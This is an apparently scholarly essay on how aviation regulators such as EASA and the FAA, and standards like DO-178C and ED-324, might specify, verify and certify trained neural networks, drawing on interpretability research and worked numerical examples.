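Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training doesn't alter a program's code, only the values that the code reads from memory. DO-178C already has a category for such values, called parameter data items. These are sets of data, such as a database or a configuration table, that affect how software behaves without changing the executable code. Developers write requirements for these data and verify them. Perhaps they could do the same with a network's weights.

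Most parameter data can be checked against facts about the world, without knowing what a designer intended. For example, a runway's actual length determines the correct entry in a table, so if the table says 2,400 metres, a checker can compare that with a survey.

No requirement could state the correct value for an individual weight, because networks that behave identically can have different values in the same position. Suppose a layer has ten neurons of the same kind, each connected to everything in the layers before and after it. If an engineer reorders the neurons and moves their connections with them, the network gives exactly the same output for every input. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ such arrangements, and almost any given position in the table of weights can hold different values across them.

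A network's parameters are too important to leave unchecked. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) say that the precise parameters are at least as important as the code that processes the network, and that people cannot directly understand them mathematically.

A fitted curve is a better comparison. Engineers sometimes fit a polynomial to wind-tunnel measurements and put its coefficients into flight software. The fourth coefficient may mean nothing by itself, and refitting with one more term could change it completely. So the engineers check the coefficients together by requiring the curve to stay within, say, 1% of the measurements over the whole range of speeds.

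Engineers can make the same kind of demand on a network by writing a behavioural specification for the whole set of weights, without justifying any individual weight. It is hard to check that the network meets such a specification. A curve with one input is easy to test at 1,000 closely spaced speeds, but the runway-sign network receives 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{16{,}384}$ possible pictures.

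### Boxes that stay closed

Equipment makers often buy components without seeing how they work inside. They test the component and look at how it has performed elsewhere, and DO-178C lets applicants offer a product's service history as part of their evidence. Durand and colleagues want to treat networks similarly. They "choose not to open the AI black box" and compare their approach to hardware qualification. In their view, the network and a separate set of test data are enough to build the system and check that it performs well across its operating conditions. They also argue on practical grounds that there are too many network architectures, changing too fast, for anyone to certify them individually.

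The difficulty is how much testing this takes. If a component fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the probability that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough trials without a failure to make this at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Durand and colleagues used an illustrative limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. Showing by testing alone that a network meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A limit of one in a billion for a wrong pitch angle would require about three billion. The trials also have to resemble real service, and the team must repeat them after retraining the network unless it can argue that the old results still apply.

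Conventional components rarely depend on such tests alone. A buyer who never sees an altimeter's design still knows that its maker had one, with reasons for the parts, and that the maker's engineers can consult it if the altimeter fails. A network can have the same external evidence as a bought-in component, and in time perhaps the same service history, but nobody at the company that sells it has a comparable set of reasons for its weights.

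It matters much less that nobody designed the internal parts at Level D, the lowest assurance level. Cofer describes Level D software as a black box already. Developers test it against its requirements, and DO-178C requires very little about the implementation and nothing about unintended functions. If software had no specification unless someone could give reasons for its internal parts, a lot of approved Level D software would have none either. The argument from missing reasons is stronger at Level A, where developers are supposed to account for the structure of the code.

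### Pilots

Human pilots have no design description. To license them, authorities require training, a medical certificate, written and flight tests, and experience, but no account of what each part of the brain is for. An American airline captain normally needs at least 1,500 hours of flying time, which is far too few to show a failure rate of one in a billion.

In place of design intent, examiners rely on a background they share with pilots. If a pilot can read a runway sign in sunshine, examiners assume she can read it in drizzle, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the second. Examiners also have a good idea of how people fail. Pilots get tired, become disoriented in cloud and misread instruments that look alike, and training, rosters and cockpits are designed around these weaknesses. The flight test can be short because so much is already known about people in general.

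Examiners can't make the same assumptions about a network as they do about a pilot. The 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained recognised most ordinary pictures but failed on most pixelated ones, which no one would expect of a person. Two networks with the same score can also fail on different pictures, so examiners can infer less about one network from their experience with another than they can with pilots.

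Regulators have their own reason to resist the comparison. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety warns against personifying AI and holds the people who design and develop it accountable. If a pilot makes a mistake, investigators can ask her what she was trying to do, and the regulator can retrain her or take away her licence.

Still, pilots show that safety doesn't always require a reason for each internal part. An authority needs some basis for expecting good performance in situations it hasn't tested. A design description can provide that, as the explanation of insertion sort did for lists nobody had tried. Knowledge of other pilots or a faithful compiler can also provide it. A network needs its own basis, and high test scores alone are not enough.

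### Working out the design afterwards

Researchers could perhaps supply the missing description after training. Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a network do and how they produce its outputs. Aviation practice doesn't rule out describing a system after it is built. Aravantinos and Diehl note that the software standard DO-178C sets no order for producing documents, so a team could in principle write all the traces at the end, although they don't recommend it.

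Some recent results are impressively detailed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. When it adds 36 and 59, one group of parts estimates the total, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. But the researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

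The method replaces much of the network with a substitute made of parts that are easier to interpret. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that the substitute gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. This is a serious limitation for an engineer, who cannot use a design description that predicts the wrong output about half the time to show that the real system has no unwanted function.

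Training a network to have a simpler internal structure makes it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero. They then looked for the smallest set of parts that could do simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. In the quotation mark task, one neuron detects a mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text. This account reads much like a design description, but it covers one small task, and the researchers say that scaling up the approach while keeping the models interpretable remains difficult.

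A small network in an aircraft might be easier to explain than these language models, but certification engineers don't yet treat that problem as solved either. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing interpretation methods fall short of what software certification expects, though they could help with debugging or after an accident. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether its safety arguments could include some degree of design explainability.

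Better methods may well raise these numbers, but even a complete account of what every part does would not show what any part was meant to do. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the parts that help the model add numbers ending in 6 and 9 are also active when it predicts the year in a journal citation, apparently because it adds the volume number to the year before the journal began. This could be a sensible reuse of arithmetic or an accident that will someday cause a wrong date. In ordinary software, a reviewer would look up whether the designer intended the addition routine to handle citations, but nobody designed these parts, so there is no intention to look up.

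Training could be said to give a network's parts a purpose, much as evolution gives one to the heart, but this way of assigning purpose gives the wrong result for safety. The heart also makes a noise, yet biologists say it is for pumping blood, because pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, a part of a network could be for whatever it did that lowered the loss. This is a reasonable way to use the word "purpose", but it implies that the ink detector in the skin-lesion network is working exactly as it should, because detecting ink lowered the loss.

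We object to the ink detector because doctors and patients want a diagnosis based on the lesion. That requirement applies to the whole network, so it doesn't depend on the parts having a purpose. Interpretability becomes much more useful once somebody writes this requirement down. A researcher who finds a part that responds to ink can then compare it with the requirement and call it a fault, as a reviewer does with code that can't be traced to a requirement. She doesn't need to know what anybody meant the part to do. But to show that the network has no other faults, she would need to explain the rest of it too.

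### Intent for the whole component

The argument from missing design intent therefore rules out one meaning of "specification", a design description down to the network's weights. Neither the training ingredients nor anything else that comes with a trained network provides such a description, and interpretability has so far recovered only pieces of one. The argument doesn't rule out a specification in the sense of a construction procedure, because a complete record of a training run doesn't need to give reasons for the weights it produces. It doesn't rule out a behavioural specification either, because people can intend a component to behave a certain way without intending anything for its parts.

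In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Ashmore shows how useful such an intention can be. Suppose the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, should be available only on the ground. A team might begin by requiring a signal from a switch on each main wheel strut. But the original requirement should also hold when a switch is damaged, when a crosswind makes the aircraft land on one side first, and when the wheels slide on a wet runway without turning. An engineer can identify all these cases by thinking about the purpose of the requirement, without breaking the requirement into parts. She can then check whether the training data and the tests include them.

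Guidance from NASA researchers also defines intent at the level of the component's function. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence that a learned component contributes correctly to the system's functions, judged against a validated "functional intent", and that it doesn't contribute to aircraft failures. They ask for traceability only "where applicable".

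Paul and colleagues tried writing requirements this way for a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras and networks to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They found it difficult to trace requirements to particular parts of a network, so they started from the ways its behaviour could be dangerous. One danger is a wrong estimate of the aircraft's position, which a network can't detect by itself. They used three cameras, each with its own perception system, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagreed for ten consecutive cycles. An engineer can check this requirement without knowing what any neuron does. But it would not catch a mistake that all three shared, and Paul and colleagues say several hard questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the approach.

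For small networks, engineers can sometimes find unintended behaviour without a design description or a large number of tests. Cofer reports an analysis that used Marabou, a program that searches mathematically for inputs that break a stated rule, to check a collision-avoidance network. As the engineers expected, the network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The engineers could see that this was wrong without knowing what any of the weights were for, because they had decided beforehand what the aircraft should do.

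## What does European aviation guidance require of a learned component?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the European Union. Under its guidance, a team first decides what a learned component must do and then collects data for it, much as the engineers in Cofer's example had already decided which way an aircraft should turn. The main document is Issue 2 of a concept paper, published in March 2024, which covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. It is not law, and EASA does not present it as definitive. But companies can use it to prepare applications until formal rules exist, and EASA may refer to it when setting the terms of a certification project.

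EASA calls its approach *learning assurance* and describes the aim as assurance that a system behaves as intended at an appropriate level of performance, and that the trained network copes well enough with new inputs and disturbances. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) paraphrase the definition in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* as all the actions that give enough confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required. Both versions assume that someone has already stated the intended behaviour or the required performance.

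In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that assurance should shift towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and the learning and its verification. In EASA's process, the requirements still come before the data and the team checks the data against them, so this shift does not mean that data replace requirements.

### From a V to a W

EASA represents the process as a W-shaped diagram, which it developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software using machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on a follow-up project, explains the steps.

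The outer arms match the ordinary V, with requirements at the top left and their verification at the top right. The team works down from the requirements through data management to training, then up to a test of the trained network. It then goes down again to put the network on the aircraft's computer, and back up to test that version. The second descent is needed because teams usually train a network on one kind of computer and run it in flight on another, and converting it can change its outputs. The parts of the system that involve no learning go through an ordinary V at the same time.

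The follow-up project's example was a system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft in camera images. The sections below follow one requirement for such a system through the W, using invented numbers.

### Requirements before data

Suppose the system must warn the pilot at least 20 seconds before another aircraft could reach them, and two aircraft can approach each other at 100 metres per second. The network then has to find aircraft 2 kilometres away. A separate tracking program combines the results from successive images, so the network can miss an aircraft in some of them. The designers require the network to find any aircraft with a wingspan of at least 10 metres, between 200 metres and 2 kilometres away, in at least 95% of daylight images.

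Under objective DA-02 of the concept paper, the team records this requirement along with all the others the system's designers have allocated to the component. EASA lists requirements for safety, information security, function, operation and interfaces. The operational ones include recording data and detecting inputs unlike those the network was designed for. For example, the traffic team might require the component to report itself unavailable after dark.

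The 95% requirement does not yet cover haze, glare or what is behind the other aircraft. Under DA-03, the team therefore defines an operational design domain (ODD), which is a set of parameters with a range for each. Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers apply this term to the whole vehicle, while EASA uses it only for the learned component and calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain (OD).

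The component's ODD is usually more detailed because it has to describe the network's input. At 2 kilometres, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan covers an angle of 10/2,000 = 0.005 radians. If each pixel covers 0.0005 radians, the aircraft is 10 pixels wide at that distance and 100 pixels wide at 200 metres. The ODD might include this width, the height of the sun, the visibility and the background. EASA suggests adding properties of the camera image such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can also depend on another, so the team could require a greater minimum width in haze.

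The team traces the ODD's parameters to those of the OD where they correspond, but the ranges may differ. If the aircraft flies at night, the OD includes night, but the ODD can exclude it if the rest of the system can manage without the network then. In exceptional cases, the ODD can have a wider range than the OD to improve performance. The traffic team might include aircraft up to 2.5 kilometres away so that the training images extend beyond the required distance. If the team writes down both ranges, a reviewer can tell what the customer wants from what only helps the network learn. This helps with the problem of the British traffic-sign recogniser, whose developers might train it on foreign signs that the customer doesn't need.

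Under DA-04, the team writes data quality requirements for all the data it will use for training, testing and verification. These cover:

- the data's relevance to the intended use, and their completeness and representativeness
- their origin, and the ability to trace them through every processing step
- the labelling process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- protection against corruption
- the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

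The traffic team could calculate the distance for each image from the satellite positions of both aircraft. If the two clocks differ by half a second and the aircraft are approaching at 100 metres per second, the distance will be wrong by 50 metres. At that speed, a requirement for accuracy within 20 metres would limit the clock error to 0.2 seconds. A reviewer could then reject a dataset with a larger clock error, even if a network fitted it well.

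The team must also validate all these requirements (DA-07). For the ODD, EASA wants experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component to check that the parameters and ranges are correct and complete. For example, they might notice that the ODD omits sunlight reflecting off the sea.

### Can the team show that the data are good enough?

The team then collects and labels images to meet the requirements, checking them at each step. EASA prefers real data for the test set but allows synthetic data to supplement it, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can do. Synthetic images would suit cases where two aircraft pass 200 metres apart, because few pilots would be willing to fly that close often enough to fill a dataset.

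EASA explains that a test set is independent when it shares no data points with the other sets. This wording is weaker than it sounds, because it allows neighbouring video frames to go into different sets. The traffic team would do better to require that all images from one flight go into the same set.

Completeness is harder to show. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into cells, and count the images in each cell. With 10 parameters and 5 intervals for each, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ cells. A million images would leave nearly 90% of them empty even if no two images fell in the same cell. Some combinations may be impossible, but somebody has to identify them. The count also misses anything that isn't a parameter, and EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

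A dataset is representative if the team sampled its images independently and in the right proportions. For a single variable such as altitude, standard statistical tests can check whether a sample matches a given distribution. For images, EASA discusses building a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended conditions. The team still needs reliable information about what those conditions look like, and EASA calls this one of the major difficulties.

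Completeness and representativeness can also conflict when a condition is rare, like the child running into the road. For completeness, the team may want hundreds of images of a small aircraft in front of a low sun, but adding them makes the set less representative unless the team gives them less weight in the results.

EASA commissioned a research project to find practical methods. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports two years of work by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tried methods on small datasets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech in several accents, with a target word error rate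 of 10%. The second was finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was reproducing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

Most of the methods for assessing whether a dataset is complete and representative were of some use. Ideally they would isolate each factor, but none could isolate even a subset of them. The MLEAP Consortium calls the information they provide "fuzzy" and concludes that experts must interpret it carefully. No single method or tool was enough on its own, and experiments with numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. Whether a dataset meets the requirement to be complete and representative therefore remains largely a matter of expert judgement.

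The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and using the trained network to improve those data afterwards. If the network misses aircraft over snow, the team can collect more pictures of snow. This is sensible, but the feedback depends on which network the team trained, so it reveals that network's weaknesses better than it shows that the data cover the ODD.

### Requirements for the training run

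Under LM-01 and LM-02, the team describes the network's architecture and writes requirements for the training process before training starts. These cover the learning algorithm, the loss, the method for setting the initial parameters, the hardware and software, and the expected performance on each dataset. EASA also asks the team to describe the link between the loss and the performance metrics. The traffic network's loss might add up small position errors for the aircraft it detects, while the requirement counts the aircraft it misses completely. Training could then lower the loss by locating large, nearby aircraft more precisely without finding any more of the distant ones. The team would have to explain why a lower loss should mean fewer misses, or choose a different loss.

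Some of these are derived requirements. As with ordinary software, the team must validate them and pass them to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment (DA-08 and DA-09).

EASA also wants evidence that the team can reproduce the training process (LM-07) and an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is (LM-11). To test stability, the team might replace some images, change some labels or vary the random starting parameters, then see how much the results change. EASA leaves the team to propose metrics and acceptable levels for stability, so a team that compares only averages could miss differences between the trained networks. For example, the ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would look very stable by their average accuracy on ordinary pictures, although they often disagreed about individual pictures.

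### Testing the network twice

The team tests the trained network on the test set and gives the results to the safety assessors (LM-09). It also runs tests derived from the requirements (LM-10). It checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the output too much anywhere in the ODD (LM-12). Robustness tests (LM-13) include fog and snow, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial cases, which are not derived from the requirements but might still disrupt the expected behaviour.

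Suppose the traffic network finds the aircraft in only 93% of the test images. The team could collect more data, change the training settings or narrow the ODD, for instance by excluding haze. If the team retrains the network after studying the failures, it may need a new test set, because EASA warns that repeating this process can invalidate the old one. The runway-sign network's developers kept using the same test pictures, so they would probably have needed a new set.

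Narrowing the ODD is the most delicate of these options because it lets the finished product influence the standard used to judge it. EASA allows a team to restrict the ODD to conditions in which the network performs well enough. This would be circular if the ODD were the only standard. But if the OD includes haze, the system must still warn pilots in haze. Designers who exclude haze from the ODD must therefore find another way to provide the warning or change the limits on the aircraft's use, and a regulator can see either change.

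Good average performance can also hide a weak spot. For example, the network might find 97% of aircraft overall but only 80% of distant ones over forest. For the final check on the trained network (LM-16), EASA suggests evaluating performance across every pair of ODD parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and if each parameter has 5 intervals, each pair has 25 combinations. The team would then examine 1,125 combinations instead of almost ten million cells. Distance and background are one of the pairs, so the team would discover the problem. It might miss a problem that occurs only with distant aircraft over forest at sunset, because that involves three parameters.

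Together with a repeated check of the data (DM-08), this is EASA's nearest equivalent to structural coverage analysis. It shows which conditions the tests included but not which parts of the network they exercised. EASA therefore says it supports confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, and adds further support from studies of how the network reaches its outputs.

The team next converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, removing parts needed only for training and perhaps using simpler arithmetic. If rounding reduces the score from 95.2% to 94.8%, the network no longer meets the 95% requirement. EASA therefore has the team repeat the test on the converted network and check that it has kept the properties that matter (IMP-06 and IMP-08). The team then tests it on the real hardware and with the sensors it will use (IMP-11). Ordinary guidance covers most of this stage, though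 EASA notes that some chips common in machine learning, such as graphics processors, will need separate guidance. Finally, the team verifies each of the component's requirements, including the original 95% requirement, in the complete system (DA-10).

### How much a test score guarantees

The remaining difficulty is how the network will perform on images that nobody has tested. LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network could do in service than in development. Write $E_{in}$ for its error rate on the training data and $E_{out}$ for its expected error rate in operation. The gap is $G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$, and a bound has the form

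$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the team can tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the team happened to draw an unrepresentative dataset.

The classic bound that EASA gives uses the number of training examples $n$ and the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible a family of networks is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

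$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a simple classifier with $d = 10$, trained on 10,000 examples, the gap is below about 0.09 with 99% confidence. So if the classifier errs on 2% of the training examples, its error rate in operation should be below 11%. For a network with $d$ equal to one million, ten million examples guarantee only a gap below 0.55. To guarantee a gap below 0.01, the team would need about 124 billion examples.

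The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels show why the formula does badly here. A network that can match any labels on its training set has a $d$ at least about as large as $n$, and with $d = n$ the right-hand side is more than 0.83. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks these bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. The MLEAP Consortium lists some alternative measures, based on the size of a network's weights, that correlate *negatively* with generalisation, so networks with better values tend to do worse on new data.

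EASA therefore points to bounds from the test set, which don't depend on how complex the network is. For a network that the team has already fixed, a standard inequality gives

$$P(E_{out} > E_{test} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2},$$

where $E_{test}$ is the error rate on $m$ independent test images. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.015. If the traffic network misses 3% of the aircraft in the test, the team can be 99% confident that it misses fewer than 4.6% in operation, which meets the requirement.

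This is useful evidence, but it relies on strong assumptions. The images must be independent, and 10,000 frames from 20 flights are not. They must also cover operating conditions in the same proportions as in service, which the MLEAP methods could not establish without experts. The result applies to the average over the whole ODD, so the component could still miss nearly every aircraft in some rare condition.

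### What each ingredient has to satisfy

In EASA's process, training data are therefore something that requirements apply to, and not where the requirements come from. Cima and colleagues describe datasets that developers create "according to the requirements". The same is true of the other training ingredients:

| Ingredient or product | What the team checks it against | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
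| Training set | Data quality requirements and the ODD | DA-04, DM-07 |
| Loss | Its link to the performance metrics | LM-02 |
| Architecture | Requirements for the choice of model | LM-01, LM-02 |
| Random choices in training | The stability and reproducibility of the results | LM-07, LM-11 |
| Trained network | Requirements for the component | LM-09, LM-10 |

The runway-sign team, by contrast, counted their datasets among the high-level requirements. Under EASA's scheme, their written rules about airports, weather and times of day would be data quality requirements, but the images would be a product that has to satisfy them.

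EASA separates the specification from the training data even more clearly when a company buys a ready-made network. The buyer must still write requirements for the component, define the ODD and collect a test set, but it does not need training or validation sets. It can rely on the supplier's documents for much of the evidence EASA wants about training, if they are good enough. The buyer must also analyse whether the network suits the requirements, and deactivate any functions it won't use. It can therefore check the network against its own requirements without having the training set.

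The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE takes a similar position in its draft standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering). The committee says that system-level requirements guide performance, data quality and process. Once deployed, a network counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

### Below the written requirements

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) accepts that a network's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements" (their step-by-step refinement on the left of the V). It adds that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process that produced it.

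In the traffic example, the most detailed requirement from flow-down is to detect 95% of aircraft at least 10 pixels wide. For an ordinary program, engineers would then specify which pixel patterns count as an aircraft. For a learned component, the next detailed document is a description of the trained network, which the team records after testing (LM-15). Programmers implement the network from this description and can find their own mistakes by comparing their implementation with it.

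That description can't show whether the network learned the right thing. Suppose the pilots who flew the other aircraft for the recordings always kept their landing lights on for safety. A network that mostly detects bright lights could then pass every test on those recordings. Its description would be accurate, and the version on the aircraft would match it. The team would notice only if someone thought to make lights an ODD parameter, or studied the network and found that it relied on them. They could then call this reliance a fault, like the skin-lesion network's reliance on ink, because the requirement is to find aircraft.

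The labels also supply some meaning that the requirements lack. An annotator may have to decide how to label a glider half hidden by cloud, or an aircraft parked on an airfield below. EASA has the team write and review annotation requirements, which can settle such cases if somebody anticipates them. Annotators decide the rest by looking at the images. The data therefore still add detail to the specification, as Delseny and colleagues argued, but under EASA's process that detail can be corrected to match the higher-level requirements.

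EASA also gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the component, or how to keep the two traceable to each other, according to Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center. They propose a series of steps and tables for doing so. When they tried their method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables, they got a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. The method covers only some of EASA's objectives, and they say it would not be enough for a complete assurance case.

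### Rules still in draft

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules, but none of them is final. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

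In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, AI that works from explicit logic or knowledge, and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. EASA still lists it as a proposal.

ED-324 is also unpublished. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that month. The target is now the end of December. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting reports on example uses and on reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

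Both bodies exclude the riskiest uses for now. Issue 2 does not accept networks that continue to learn in service. It allows unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled training examples, only at Level D, partly because generalisation is harder to guarantee. The August 2025 draft of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, and SAE International and EUROCAE say developers cannot use it above Level C. That limit would rule out guiding an aircraft that taxis itself, the most ambitious use that Dmitriev and his co-authors considered for their sign-reading network.

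## What does the US aviation regulator count as intended behaviour?

EASA wrote objectives for machine learning before approving applications. The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to work on real projects first and write general guidance from what it learns. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), this can work because US rules already require every aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The rules don't prescribe how to build the system, so the FAA expects them to suit trained networks as well as they suited conventional software.

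The detailed guidance on how to meet those rules fits learned systems less well. The FAA's web page *Technical Discipline* (2024) warns that assuring the safety of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA thinks learning breaks the links between levels of requirements, because engineers cannot derive requirements that directly describe a trained network. It treats the network itself as the lowest level of requirements.

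The runway-sign developers also treated the network itself as a requirement. But a network can't violate a requirement that consists of the network, so engineers need a higher-level standard to check whether it learned the right thing. This makes it important what the FAA means by a network's intended function.

### One project at a time

An applicant who wants to put a network in an aircraft first agrees on an *issue paper* with the FAA. The paper records how the applicant will show that the project meets the rules where existing guidance doesn't cover it. The FAA wants early projects to carry little risk. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation, and gives learning AI a lower priority. In 2024 it thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible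 in three to five years.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) gives a reason for concentrating on the finished product. Pham, the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on AI, argues that a component's requirements come from the system around it, so they should be the same whether engineers program or train the component. He argues that how engineers verify those requirements shouldn't depend on that choice either.

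This helps to explain why the FAA, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, is concerned that ED-324, the draft international standard, emphasises the development process rather than evaluation of the network that goes into service. On Pham's view, good records of a training run can't excuse a network that fails its requirements. That seems right, but engineers can test only a tiny share of a network's possible inputs. As part of learning assurance, EASA asks for evidence that a team collected its data carefully, which is some of the little evidence engineers have about how the network will behave on the other inputs.

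The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a list of considerations for applicants by the end of 2024, and to follow them in early 2026 with position papers on particular uses of machine learning. The FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The AI policy that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued in August covers the department's internal use of AI, not aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

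*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a congressional bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill is mainly about electric air taxis and similar aircraft.

### A network that recommends an altitude

The best altitude for an airliner changes during a flight, partly because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilots. The conventional algorithm for calculating this altitude needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company and the FAA agreed on a way to certify it.

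Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm. The network only makes recommendations, and a pilot always decides whether to follow them, so the function is Level D. This let both sides work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence. It described the network's architecture and intended use, including its operational design domain (ODD). It explained how the company had collected and prepared the training data and which tools and settings it had used to train the network. It also gave test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for an advisory function.

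The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not accept that Collins could use less rigour because the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

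The agreement is good evidence that the existing process can accommodate a network, but this was an easy case. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so Collins didn't have to account for the network's weights. Engineers can also use the algorithm that the network replaced to work out the right answer for a new flight, but nobody has an equivalent algorithm for recognising a runway in a photograph.

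### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics, then show that the deployed system meets them. Their list is an industry summary of the FAA's remarks, so an FAA policy may word the characteristics differently.

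The table applies the list to an imaginary network that recommends altitudes for aircraft weighing between 50 and 80 tonnes. The requirements in the last column are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 50 feet for every example |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, inside its ODD (intended) or outside it (unintended) | No recommendation below 50 or above 80 tonnes |
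| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | At most 100 feet on average |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is | 99% confidence that the average error is below 100 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 60 feet for a change of 0.1 tonnes |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | An example at least every 0.2 tonnes |

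Testers could measure several of these on a finished network without knowing how it was trained, as Pham would want. But precision and data completeness make the data part of the standard. A model is precise if it agrees with the outputs that the modelling data specify. The data must cover every valid input because, according to the summary, they are needed "to define the intended behavior". If all the examples come from aircraft below 75 tonnes, the data don't define the right altitude at 78 tonnes, even though that weight is inside the ODD.

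The FAA's position therefore partly resembles that of Banks and Ashmore, who treat training data as low-level requirements, and has the same weakness. If the program that produced the examples used the wrong fuel consumption figures, a network that reproduced the resulting mistakes exactly would count as precise.

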